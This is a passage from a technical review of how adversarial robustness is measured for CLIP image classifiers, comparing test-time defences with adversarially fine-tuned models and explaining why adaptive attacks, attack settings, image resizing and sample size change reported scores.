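The mathematics explains both why CLIPure-Cos fails and why it hardly affects clean images. Write *a* for the image's vector and *b* for the template's. The gradient that each purification step follows is

$$\nabla_a\cos(a,b)=\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\Big(\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}-\cos(a,b)\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\Big).$$

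The gradient is always perpendicular to the image's vector *a*, so a step turns *a* towards the template. But CLIPure-Cos uses a step size of 30, which is very large for a vector of length 1. Suppose the image and the template start with a cosine similarity of 0.2, or 78 degrees apart. The first step turns the vector by 88 degrees, past the template. The second turns it back by 79 degrees, to within 9 degrees of where it started. The vector keeps swinging back and forth, and because the number of steps is even, it stops near its starting point, about 20 degrees away after ten steps.

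The formula also shows that the method couldn't have repaired an attacked vector with a better step size. The gradient is a mixture of *a* and *b*, so the final vector is one too. For a class with text vector *t*<sub>k</sub>, the final score is proportional to

$$u\,(a_0\cdot t_k)+v\,(b\cdot t_k),$$

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the vector before purification, and the numbers *u* and *v* are the same for all classes. The first part is the score that the attack has already corrupted. The second depends on how close the class name is to the blank template, not on what the picture shows. Purification therefore adds no information about which class the attacker hid.

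CLIPure-Diff was much more robust under Square Attack, scoring 74.61% on CIFAR-10 and an average of 59.89% over 13 datasets, which its developers present as a new record. The comparison with TeCoA and FARE is doubtful because their rows show exactly the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 that figure is 95.51%, but the paper elsewhere reports less than 80% for both. These rows probably contain results for unmodified CLIP.

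The developers also attacked CLIPure-Diff with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the defence normally but computes gradients as if the defence did nothing. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, although an older table still in the paper gives 94.6% under BPDA. One successful attack is enough to show that CLIPure-Diff has almost no white-box robustness. Its high score under Square Attack applies only to attackers limited to queries of that kind. Random noise in the defence may have raised that score, as it did for the noise-injecting defence that Dong and colleagues tested.

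In this case, a single software setting turned a score near zero into an apparent record, which also illustrates why RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop for each image.

### Scores and cost per image

The table lists the main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results, with accuracy on clean and attacked images in per cent. The TAPT results are for the version that uses only visual prompts.

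| Defence | Encoder | Attack | Budget | Did the attack run through the defence? | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | ImageNet, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, two steps | probably ViT-B/32 | PGD-10 | 1/255 | no | 81.18 / 28.75 | 49.39 / 38.41 |
| TTC, five steps | probably ViT-B/32 | PGD-10 | 4/255 | no | 81.18 / 28.51 | 34.00 / 12.68 |
| TAPT | ViT-B/16 | PGD-100 | 1/255 | apparently not | – | 66.9 / 40.1 |
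| CLIPure-Cos | ViT-L/14 | two APGD attacks | 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 4/255 (ImageNet) | yes, with incomplete gradients | 95.6 / 91.1 | 76.3 / 72.6 |
| CLIPure-Diff | ViT-L/14 | two APGD attacks | 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 4/255 (ImageNet) | yes, with incomplete gradients | 95.2 / 88.0 | 73.1 / 65.0 |
| CLIPure-Cos, corrected test | probably ViT-L/14 | Square Attack | 8/255 | yes, by queries | 95.51 / 3.32 | – |
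| CLIPure-Diff, corrected test | probably ViT-L/14 | Square Attack | 8/255 | yes, by queries | 93.95 / 74.61 | – |

The scores under attack do not reliably rank the defences, because the attackers had different budgets and different knowledge. For example, TTC's 28.75% and CLIPure-Cos's withdrawn 91.1% both come from attacks that lacked correct gradients for the defended system, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which defence is stronger.

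Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once and then adds no time per image, whereas a test-time defence adds time to every image. *CLIPure* reports the time per image on one RTX 4090 graphics card, averaged over 100 CIFAR-10 images. Plain CLIP took 0.36 milliseconds, CLIPure-Cos 0.41 and CLIPure-Diff about 10. DiffPure, which cleans pixels with a diffusion model, took 2.22 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long as plain CLIP. CLIPure-Cos adds so little time because it works only on the final vector and never runs the encoder again.

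Wang, Chen and colleagues report that TAPT adds 95 milliseconds of processing time per image on an A100 GPU with visual prompts alone, and about 165 with both visual and text prompts. At 165 milliseconds per image, a million images would take about 46 extra hours.

The amount of computation TTC needs depends on the image. By a count from its algorithm, an image that passes the threshold goes through the encoder twice. A counterattacked image needs four forward and two backward passes with two counterattack steps, or seven forward and five backward passes with five steps. Contrastive spectral rectification also needs at least two forward passes, one for the image and one for its blurred copy, and runs its gradient steps only on images that fail the similarity check. An attacker could therefore slow either system down by sending images that trigger the full defence, whether or not they end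 up misclassified.

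## What happens when the attack is designed for the defence

The TTC paper attacks plain CLIP, and the CLIPure paper attacks the defended system but uses incomplete gradients. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and looks for images that fool the whole system. This is the fairer test, because the defence is part of the classifier in use.

### Why a fixed attack misses so much

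If a defence alters the image before classification, gradients computed on plain CLIP point in the wrong direction, because the final label comes from the altered image. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute gradients through the alteration, or approximate them as the BPDA attack on CLIPure-Diff did.

A randomised defence produces a different gradient on each run, so successive attack steps partly cancel out. Averaging the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT), gives the attack a useful direction but takes more computation.

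Many CLIP defences also decide whether to act. They compute some signal from the image, leave the image alone if the signal looks normal, and correct it otherwise. Let G be the set of allowed changes that leave the signal looking normal, C the plain classifier and C′ the classifier with the correction. The image counts as robust only if

$$\min\Big(\min_{\delta\in G}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x+\delta)=y\big],\ \min_{\delta\notin G}\mathbf{1}\big[C'(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big)=1.$$

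A defence that relies on detecting attacked images can be broken by a single error, whether it flags a clean image or misses an attacked one. Developers often show that their signal separates clean images from PGD images almost perfectly, but that result covers only the images PGD found. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 has many other images to try, since changes about one-fifteenth that size often fool plain CLIP.

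### Re-tests from 2018 to 2022

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported breaking thirteen more, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

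*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences, all for ordinary image classifiers, that adapt to each image at test time. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

| Defence | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Same model without the defence (%) | Classification time, compared with no defence |
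|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50 (34.5 when reproduced) | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised online purification | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| One-step learned purification | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
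| Score-based purification | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine scores fell, four of them by more than half. Croce, Gowal and colleagues conclude that four defences (SODEF, Hedge Defense, AID-purifier and reversal) weakened a model that was already robust. Three of those losses are only one or two points, so it may be safer to say that the defences did not help. Score-based purification gained the most, 33.7 points over an undefended model with no robustness, but adversarially trained classifiers do better without extra computation at test time.

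Like TTC, Hedge Defense uses PGD to alter each image before classifying it. It increases the classifier's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than right ones. With attack images made against the undefended model, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 63.0% to 65.9%. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy was 61.0%.

The anti-adversary defence changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, which almost never changes the prediction. It appeared to improve robustness because it disrupted attacks that use confidence scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy after 10,000 queries was 66.6% with or without the defence.

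Some developers got misleading results from AutoAttack itself. By default, it returns the original image if the attack fails or if the model already misclassified the image. If someone runs it on a robust model and passes the results to a defence, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on such images, but 52.2% when Croce, Gowal and colleagues used APGD's perturbed images, including those that had not fooled the original model. AutoAttack is also not designed to make a mistake more confident once it has found one, so its images may be easy for a defence to repair. This could explain why TAPT scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

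### CLIP-MAD and the assumed difference

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about CLIP. It finds that six recent test-time defences are substantially less robust than reported and that basic adaptive attacks defeat them. All six use a measurement that supposedly differs between clean and attacked images to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction.

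The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets this assumption. It searches for a wider range of adversarial images than the defence was designed for, including ones for which the measurement gives the wrong signal. It doesn't compute full gradients through the defence, and it can be added to other attacks. It markedly reduced the robustness of the defences across 13 datasets.

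The abstract does not name the six defences or give their scores, so it is unclear whether CLIPure was among them. CLIPure fits the description poorly because it purifies every vector and has no signal for when to act. TTC and contrastive spectral rectification fit it well, as do several newer methods. *TTP* (2025) pads the image and measures how a similarity score shifts. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* relies on the observation that attacked images move in one dominant direction under various transformations, while clean images move in scattered directions.

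Much of this work criticises TTC's signal and proposes a better one. *TTP* finds that the signal has low detection accuracy and transfers poorly to other datasets and architectures. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* attributes TTC's weakness under strong attacks partly to its all-or-nothing threshold, and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) looks for a more selective test by studying CLIP's response to different noise levels. These changes may well detect ordinary PGD images better, but they don't answer the CLIP-MAD objection, because an attacker can use other kinds of images.

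In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), Jiang, Dong and colleagues extend TTC with DOC, which adds random sideways steps and momentum to the counterattack. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, DOC scores 38.14% on CIFAR-10 and 24.64% on ImageNet, compared with 30.25% and 13.07% for TTC in the same tests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them, but their main tests use only PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

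The DOC paper is unclear about whether attacked images move more or less than clean ones when noise is added. According to its text they move more, but under its formula DOC counterattacks the images that move less, as TTC does.

### ATAC: a defence that can read the label from the attack

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) presents a defence that corrects CLIP's image vector and, unlike most papers on such defences, reports scores under adaptive attack. The defence makes five altered views of each image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If the shifts from the image's vector to the views' vectors point in nearly the same direction (their average cosine similarity to the mean shift is above 0.85), ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its vector by seven times the mean shift.

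Under PGD-10 at 4/255, ATAC scores 91.80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.39% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to identify the country where a photograph was taken, it scores 65.55% under attack and 16.45% on clean images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so both scores under attack are too high.

A little algebra suggests how an attack can help the defence. Let *a* be the vector of the attacked image and *m* the mean vector of the five views. Moving from *a* towards *m* by seven times the distance between them gives

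$$a+7(m-a)=7m-6a.$$

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which is apparently a mistake, since the printed sign would push the vector further from the views.) The score of a class with text vector *t*<sub>k</sub> is then proportional to 7(*m* · *t*<sub>k</sub>) − 6(*a* · *t*<sub>k</sub>). The second term favours the class that the attacked image matches *least*. An ordinary untargeted attack uses the true label to push the image away from the true class, so the defence can recover the label from the attack, even for images that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

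Su and Balogh suspected something like this and tested it by raising the PGD budget to 127.5/255. ATAC's CIFAR-10 score rose to 98.25%. But an attacker with that budget can make every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy is at most 10%.

ATAC was then tested at the normal budget against attacks that reveal less about the true label. On CIFAR-10, it scored 59.70% when the attack stopped at the first misclassification, 54.95% when it moved the image's vector without using labels, and 53.50% when it aimed at a chosen wrong class. Over six datasets, ATAC's average score fell from 81.4% under ordinary PGD to 54.1%, 37.5% and 35.4% under these three attacks. None of them accounts for the defence, so an attacker who doesn't know about ATAC could remove more than half of its apparent robustness by choosing a target class.

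*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a similar fault in tests of the DefendCLIP defence. Images that CLIP already misclassifies can count as robust after the correction, which inflates the score most on datasets where CLIP does badly. *ReACT-CLIP* therefore attacks only images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, so its percentages are not directly comparable with ordinary robust accuracies.

### ATAC and TTC under adaptive attack

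Su and Balogh built two adaptive attacks on ATAC. The first is designed to make plain CLIP misclassify an image while keeping the correction switched off. The second, which was more effective, allows the correction to run and is designed to make the corrected vector wrong. They tested TTC with corresponding attacks, one of which comes from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*.

The table compares ordinary PGD-10 with the stronger adaptive attack, both at 4/255. It also includes PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at 4/255, for comparison. All scores are percentages for ViT-B/32.

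| Dataset | TTC, PGD-10 | TTC, adaptive | ATAC, PGD-10 | ATAC, adaptive | PMG-AFT, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06 | 0.83 | 86.27 | 5.83 | 10.80 |
| Caltech256 | 27.25 | 4.58 | 90.86 | 15.83 | 13.68 |
| Oxford Pets | 24.64 | 0.00 | 87.46 | 10.83 | 5.10 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.84 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 4.17 | 0.40 |
| EuroSAT | 13.57 | 0.83 | 66.57 | 6.25 | 10.36 |
| DTD (textures) | 11.40 | 0.42 | 76.06 | 3.33 | 5.21 |
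| Average | 16.5 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

Both defences lose at least 90% of their measured robustness. The averages here are calculated from the rows and differ slightly from those printed in the paper. The adaptive scores all match whole numbers of images out of 240, so each has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The tests do not include CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

The appendix lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive test, half of what TTC normally uses. The comparison with ATAC is therefore flawed, because the smaller budget may have made TTC easier to break. ATAC's developers designed the attack themselves and gave it only ten steps, so a longer or better attack might lower ATAC's scores further.

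### What defenders can reply

Real attackers may not know about the defence, and a score from an otherwise sensible attack on plain CLIP does describe that situation. But ATAC lost over half its average score to a targeted attack that used no knowledge of the defence, and the anti-adversary defence failed against an attacker who saw only labels. It is also strange to rely on secrecy when the defence's method is published.

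Some developers have argued that adaptive attacks on their defences are infeasible. Closed-loop control, for example, corrects a network's internal activations, and its developers claimed that an attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and that the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out that an attack can succeed while the corrections are still active, and that approximate gradients may be good enough. With such gradients, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

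Su and Balogh make the more modest claim that an advantage of ATAC is that it takes longer to attack. Their adaptive attack takes 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds against TTC. Attacking a thousand images protected by ATAC would take about 11 minutes, which is unlikely to deter anyone. A defence that is slow to attack is a greater obstacle to researchers, who must attack thousands of images to measure a score, than to a criminal, who needs only one image to work.

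A better argument for ATAC is that it still improves on plain CLIP. At 4/255 it scores 7.7%, while plain CLIP scores practically zero, and it lowers clean accuracy by only two or three points on average. TTC's 1.1% is a much less persuasive improvement.

Developers also propose combining a test-time defence with a fine-tuned encoder. Jiang and colleagues report that DOC adds 4 to 5 points to such encoders under PGD-10 at 1/255. Hedge Defense had similar reported gains of 2 to 4 points on robust classifiers, but they disappeared under adaptive attack. DOC's gains need to be tested under adaptive attack before anyone relies on them.

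### Judging robustness from the gradient's shape

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes structural gradient alignment (SGA), a supplementary measure that needs no attack. It is based on the hypothesis that robust models are sensitive to changes along an image's visible structure, such as the outline of an object, while fragile models react to scattered pixels.

SGA measures the similarity between two black-and-white edge maps, one of an image and one of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that image. The score is averaged over a few images, which can be unlabelled and unrelated to the model's task because the model's own answer can be used as the label.

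They tested SGA on 38 models, including ordinary classifiers, vision-language models such as CLIP, and larger ones that answer questions about images. For each pair of models in a group, they checked whether SGA ranked the two in the same order as 50-step PGD or AutoAttack. Random ordering would agree on 50% of pairs. SGA agreed on 83.72% on average, 9.38 points more than the best competing method. When they used the known ranking of some models in a group to choose SGA's settings, agreement rose to 85.36%.

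SGA therefore predicts rankings fairly well but gets about one pair in six wrong. It doesn't estimate robust accuracy, and its scores are comparable only within a group tested on the same task with the same kind of attack. Its advantage is speed. Ranking 14 classifiers with ten images each took 18.2 seconds on one H100 GPU, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 images for a single model. The paper suggests using SGA to screen models before a full test, and says that a general theoretical link between this alignment and robustness is still missing.

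Using SGA to settle disputes about test-time defences would be risky. Its validation relies on rankings from standard attacks, which overestimate the robustness of many of these defences. SGA also needs a meaningful gradient. If a defence hides or distorts the gradient, SGA has the same problem as PGD, and if the evaluator takes the gradient from plain CLIP, the score does not measure the defence's robustness.

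### How well adversarially trained models have held up

Adversarially trained models have also lost accuracy when re-tested, but usually much less. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost three points under AutoAttack, and the ViT-L/14 scores of TeCoA and FARE fell little, if at all, in a second evaluation. PMG-AFT lost more than half of its CIFAR-10 score because its first test, PGD-10, was weak, while CLIPure-Cos lost nearly all of its score.

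The main reason is that an adversarially trained network is a fixed function, with no random steps, hidden switch or separate defence to get around, so standard gradient attacks usually work on it as intended.

Even so, not every fine-tuned model is better than every test-time defence. In the table above, PMG-AFT under PGD-10 and ATAC under adaptive attack have almost the same average, and ATAC's clean accuracy on those six datasets is much higher (57.3% against 34.1%). PMG-AFT's score would probably also be lower under AutoAttack.

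Stronger training widens the gap. FARE's ViT-B/32 encoder, trained on ImageNet at 4/255, averages 21.9% under attack at that budget. This is nearly three times ATAC's 7.7%, although the two averages cover sets of datasets that only partly overlap. ΔCLIP scores far higher than both on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its developers reported those scores themselves, but they used attacks suited to a fixed network like ΔCLIP.

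## Why the same model gets different scores in different papers

TTC is a common baseline for newer test-time defences. Its published accuracy on ImageNet under PGD-10 at 1/255 ranges from 24.6% to 38.41%. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lower figure. It tests TTC on three encoders, along with R-TPT, which tunes the prompt for each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and attacked images.

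| Source | Encoder | TTC, ImageNet | TTC, CIFAR-10 | R-TPT, ImageNet | R-TPT, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | probably ViT-B/32 | 49.39 / 38.41 | 81.18 / 28.75 | – | – |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | ViT-B/32 | 44.0 / 24.6 | 87.6 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 30.2 | 76.7 / 35.1 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | ViT-B/16 | 40.9 / 27.8 | 90.0 / 28.2 | 66.7 / 51.0 | 81.6 / 69.2 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | ViT-L/14 | 54.7 / 35.8 | 94.1 / 18.4 | 71.2 / 60.0 | 90.2 / 82.1 |

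The choice of encoder can reverse a ranking. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, TTC beats R-TPT by 8 points with ViT-B/32 but trails it by 64 points with ViT-L/14. TTC's fixed threshold may be the reason. Its developers set the threshold at 0.2 after measuring how noise affects clean images, and Wang and colleagues kept the original settings for every encoder. If noise affects ViT-L/14 more strongly, TTC will treat more attacked images as clean and leave them uncorrected.

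Prompts also affect the score. *Backdoor as Probe* uses a single template, "a photo of" plus the class name, and reports that plain CLIP with ViT-L/14 classifies 68.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. *CLIPure* averages 80 templates and reports 74.9% for the same model. *CLIPure* tested only 1,000 images, but sampling error would rarely exceed 3 points, so the prompts probably account for much of the 6.8-point gap.

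### A gap that the papers cannot explain

The two ViT-B/32 rows disagree about TTC in opposite directions. The newer test gives a score 14 points lower on ImageNet and 15 points higher on CIFAR-10. A generally stronger attack would have lowered both. Chance is not the explanation either, since TTC's scores in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* had standard deviations of only 0.07 and 0.18 points over three runs. (Chance could explain a similar gap for TTE, the defence that combines flipped and cropped views. It scored 41.35% on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 33.7% in the other, but its standard deviation was 6.14.)

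More frequent counterattacks could explain part of the difference. TTC's developers found that a higher threshold, which triggers more counterattacks, raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the newer test shows a larger loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet than the original did. But in the newer test TTC slightly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while in the original it lowered it by 4 points. The two set-ups must therefore differ in some other way too, and neither paper describes its attack and image processing in enough detail to identify it. When Jiang and colleagues re-tested TTC at 4/255, their results were within two points of the original on both datasets.

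When two papers report the same score, one may have copied it from the other instead of measuring it again. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, also list 38.41% for TTC on ImageNet. Their robust accuracies for TTC, plain CLIP, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE match those in the TTC paper to two decimal places on all ten datasets, so Liu and colleagues almost certainly copied the numbers. The ImageNet scores for TeCoA and FARE in *CLIPure* also match those in *Robust CLIP* exactly.

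### One attack name, several attacks

Plain CLIP has no defence settings that could differ between papers, yet its scores under PGD-10 at 1/255 vary widely. On PCAM, a two-class set of medical images, it scores 0.08% in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, 24.8% in *Backdoor as Probe* and 51.61% in the PMG-AFT paper. On CIFAR-10 the scores, in the same order, are 0.74%, 0.6% and 42.18%. All three papers used, or probably used, ViT-B/32. The name "PGD-10" specifies the number of steps but not their size, the starting point or the number of restarts. Ten steps that are each a hundredth of the perturbation budget, for example, would hardly change the image.

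Papers also use the name "AutoAttack" for different sets of attacks. The original has four components. *CLIPure* uses the name for two APGD attacks, as do Liu and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues use it for targeted APGD alone, with 50 steps. Leaving out components can raise the score but never lower it.

The attacker's goal can matter even more. *Backdoor as Probe* includes seven attacks on TTC that all use the same encoder (ViT-B/16), dataset (ImageNet), budget (4/255) and number of steps (50). TTC's accuracy is 25.4% when PGD pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class, 10.2% when PGD moves the image's vector away from its original position without using labels, and 2.7% when PGD lowers the image's similarity to the correct caption. APGD with that last goal reduces accuracy to 0.3%.

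R-TPT's score depends heavily on whether the attack runs through the defence. On Caltech101, Liu and colleagues list 82.0% accuracy for it under 100-step PGD at 4/255. At the smaller perturbation of 1/255, its accuracy is 51.27% under an adaptive attack through its random image views, and 45.80% when that attack averages the gradient over four draws. The encoders may differ, because the paper names ViT-B/16 only for the first test.

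### Several models called TeCoA

TeCoA is a training method, so the TeCoA weights tested differ between papers. In the next table, each model was tested with the same attack budget it was trained with, and the scores are the percentage of attacked images classified correctly.

| Source | Encoder | Training set | Attack | Budget | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT paper | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 16.48 | 40.82 |
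| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | probably ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 18.89 | 33.61 |
| PMG-AFT paper | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 8.85 | 9.96 |
| SAFT paper | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 16.21 | 29.81 |
| *Robust CLIP* | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | two APGD attacks | 1/255 | 53.2 | – |
| *Robust CLIP* | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
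| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 42.0 | 36.7 |
| ΔCLIP paper | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 42.5 | 29.7 |

Even without an attack, the TinyImageNet models differ in accuracy on ImageNet, with 43.67% in the PMG-AFT paper, 34.89% in the TTC paper and 31.85% in the SAFT paper. At least some of the disagreement under attack therefore comes from the models' weights, not from the test. The TTC paper, for example, held out a tenth of TinyImageNet for validation when training its copy.

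The training set has a much larger effect. With ViT-B/32 at 1/255, TeCoA scores at most 18.89% on ImageNet when trained on TinyImageNet and 53.2% when trained on ImageNet.

This undermines the main comparison by Liu and colleagues. Their defence, CLBP, trains small networks that adjust CLIP's visual and text prompts for each image. Trained on ImageNet, it scores 58.42% there under PGD-10. They state that the fine-tuned baselines were also trained on ImageNet, but the copied TeCoA score of 18.89% comes from a model trained on TinyImageNet. CLBP leads the ImageNet-trained TeCoA by about 5 points, assuming both used ViT-B/32, rather than the almost 40 points implied by the copied score. The ImageNet-trained TeCoA was also tested under stronger attacks.

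### Attacking before or after the image is enlarged

When CIFAR-10 images are enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels for CLIP, an attacker who alters the enlarged images can change 49 times as many pixels as one who alters the originals.

With bilinear resizing, that attacker is at least as strong at the same ℓ∞ budget. Each new pixel value is a weighted average of nearby old ones, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Write R for the resizing and δ for a change to the small image of at most ε per value. Then

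$$R(x+\delta)=Rx+R\delta,\qquad \big|(R\delta)_i\big|\le\sum_j R_{ij}\,|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

Resizing therefore turns every change within the budget on the small image into a change within the budget on the large one. An attacker who changes the large image directly can make all of those changes and many more, so the true robust accuracy cannot be higher when the attack is applied after resizing than when it is applied before. The measured score could still be higher if the attack searches the larger space badly.

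A rough calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose that resizing simply copies each pixel into a 7 × 7 block. An attacker on the small image then has to change all 49 copies by the same amount. If raising any of the 49 values harms the classifier equally, this restriction doesn't weaken the attack. If it is random whether raising or lowering each value does the harm, the effects mostly cancel, and the attack is on average about nine times weaker than one that changes each copy separately at the same ε. Real gradients probably fall between these two cases.

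OpenAI's preprocessing code for CLIP uses bicubic resizing, for which the proof does not quite hold. Some of the interpolation weights are negative, so resizing can enlarge a change by more than half at certain pixels. An attacker on the small image can therefore make a few changes that an attacker on the resized image cannot, but this is unlikely to outweigh the latter's advantage of having 49 times as many pixels to change.

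For ℓ2 attacks, the advantage can go the other way. Copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block multiplies the ℓ2 length of a change by seven, so a budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one. An evaluator who applies the usual 0.5 to the enlarged image therefore allows the attacker a much smaller change.

*Robust CLIP* attacks the original small images, whereas the PMG-AFT paper attacks the enlarged ones. Other sources differ in how clearly they describe their choice:

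- RobustBench's CIFAR-10 classifiers take 32 × 32 images directly.
- *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* runs every dataset through CLIP's preprocessing, which suggests an attack on the enlarged image. A footnote adds that preprocessing strongly affects fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, all of which have images much smaller than CLIP's input.
- *CLIPure* follows RobustBench's settings, but its description of the attack gives only the norm, the budget and the number of iterations.

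The CIFAR-10 scores for TeCoA and FARE in *Robust CLIP* are therefore comparable with RobustBench's in this respect, provided the attack budgets match. *CLIPure* compares its CIFAR-10 scores with those of purpose-built classifiers, which is fair only if its attack also changed the small images.

This effect probably accounts for the 7.4-point gap on CIFAR-10 between the ΔCLIP paper and *Robust CLIP*. On ImageNet, whose photographs don't need enlarging, the two papers' scores for TeCoA (42.5% and 44.3%) and FARE (35.4% and 33.3%) agree within sampling error.

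### How much 1,000 images can settle

If a model classifies a share *p* of N attacked images correctly, the 95% interval is about

$$p\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

At 70% robust accuracy, that is ±2.8 points for 1,000 images and ±0.9 for 10,000.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than comparing them on different images, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The difference between the scores then depends only on the images that just one model gets right. Let *b* be the number that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. Under McNemar's test, the usual one for this comparison, the difference is significant at the 5% level if (*b* − *c*)² is greater than about 3.84 × (*b* + *c*).

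*CLIPure* claims that CLIPure-Cos "uniformly outperforms" CLIPure-Diff in clean accuracy and robustness. On clean CIFAR-10 images, CLIPure-Cos scores 95.6% and CLIPure-Diff scores 95.2%, a difference of four images in 1,000. This difference cannot be statistically significant, even if the two versions are compared image by image. If they disagreed on only four images and CLIPure-Cos classified all four correctly, the result could still easily be chance, because with two equally good models, one or the other would get all four right one time in eight.

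It is also unclear whether TeCoA or FARE is more robust on CIFAR-10. For the ViT-L/14 models at 4/255, *Robust CLIP* reports a 2.5-point lead for TeCoA, while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports a 1.3-point lead for FARE. With 1,000 images, the first lead is statistically significant only if the two models' results differ on at most about 160 images, and the second only if they differ on at most about 44. Neither paper reports this number. The ΔCLIP paper also reports a 2.5-point lead for TeCoA, so the evidence slightly favours TeCoA.

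Publishing the result for each image would let readers run this test. A larger sample would also help, but it would not remove differences in image size or attack settings.

### What an average can hide

*Backdoor as Probe* presents BaP, a defence that edits one layer of CLIP so that typical attack perturbations produce a strong signal, then corrects only the images that trigger that signal. With ViT-B/16 under PGD-10 at 1/255, BaP averages 52.3% over 16 datasets and R-TPT averages 51.2%. But BaP scores lower than R-TPT on ImageNet (39.6% against 51.0%), on CIFAR-10 (59.1% against 69.2%), and on nine of the 16 datasets overall.

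BaP's higher average depends on EuroSAT's satellite images, where it leads by 19.7 points, and PCAM, where it leads by 13.6. Without those two datasets, R-TPT leads 54.1% to 53.0%. BaP's PCAM score is also suspect because it is higher under attack (52.8%) than on clean images (48.6%). BaP also scores higher under attack on a dataset of aircraft types, with all three encoders. As with ATAC, the attack may be revealing information about the true label to the defence. BaP's ImageNet score falls from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attack is also designed to suppress the warning signal.

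The gap between two methods' average scores can change with the choice of datasets. Over the 16 datasets in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, TTC beats TeCoA by 12.6 points (39.17% against 26.54%). Liu and colleagues use the same scores for only ten of those datasets, and the lead grows to 17.8 points (38.69% against 20.88%). TTC's average barely changes, but TeCoA's falls because the ten exclude several of the datasets where it scores highest, including STL-10 and PCAM.

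### What a score has to state

A robust accuracy can be compared with another only if both papers give these settings:

- the encoder and the exact weights, and for a fine-tuned model also the training set, training budget and number of epochs;
- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and whether every method faced the same ones;
- the class descriptions, including how many templates the classifier averages;
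- the image size at which the attacker makes changes, and the resizing method;
- the norm and budget, the attack's loss or target, the number and size of its steps, its restarts, and the components of AutoAttack that ran;
- for a test-time defence, its own settings, whether they stayed the same for clean and attacked images, and whether the attack ran through the defence;
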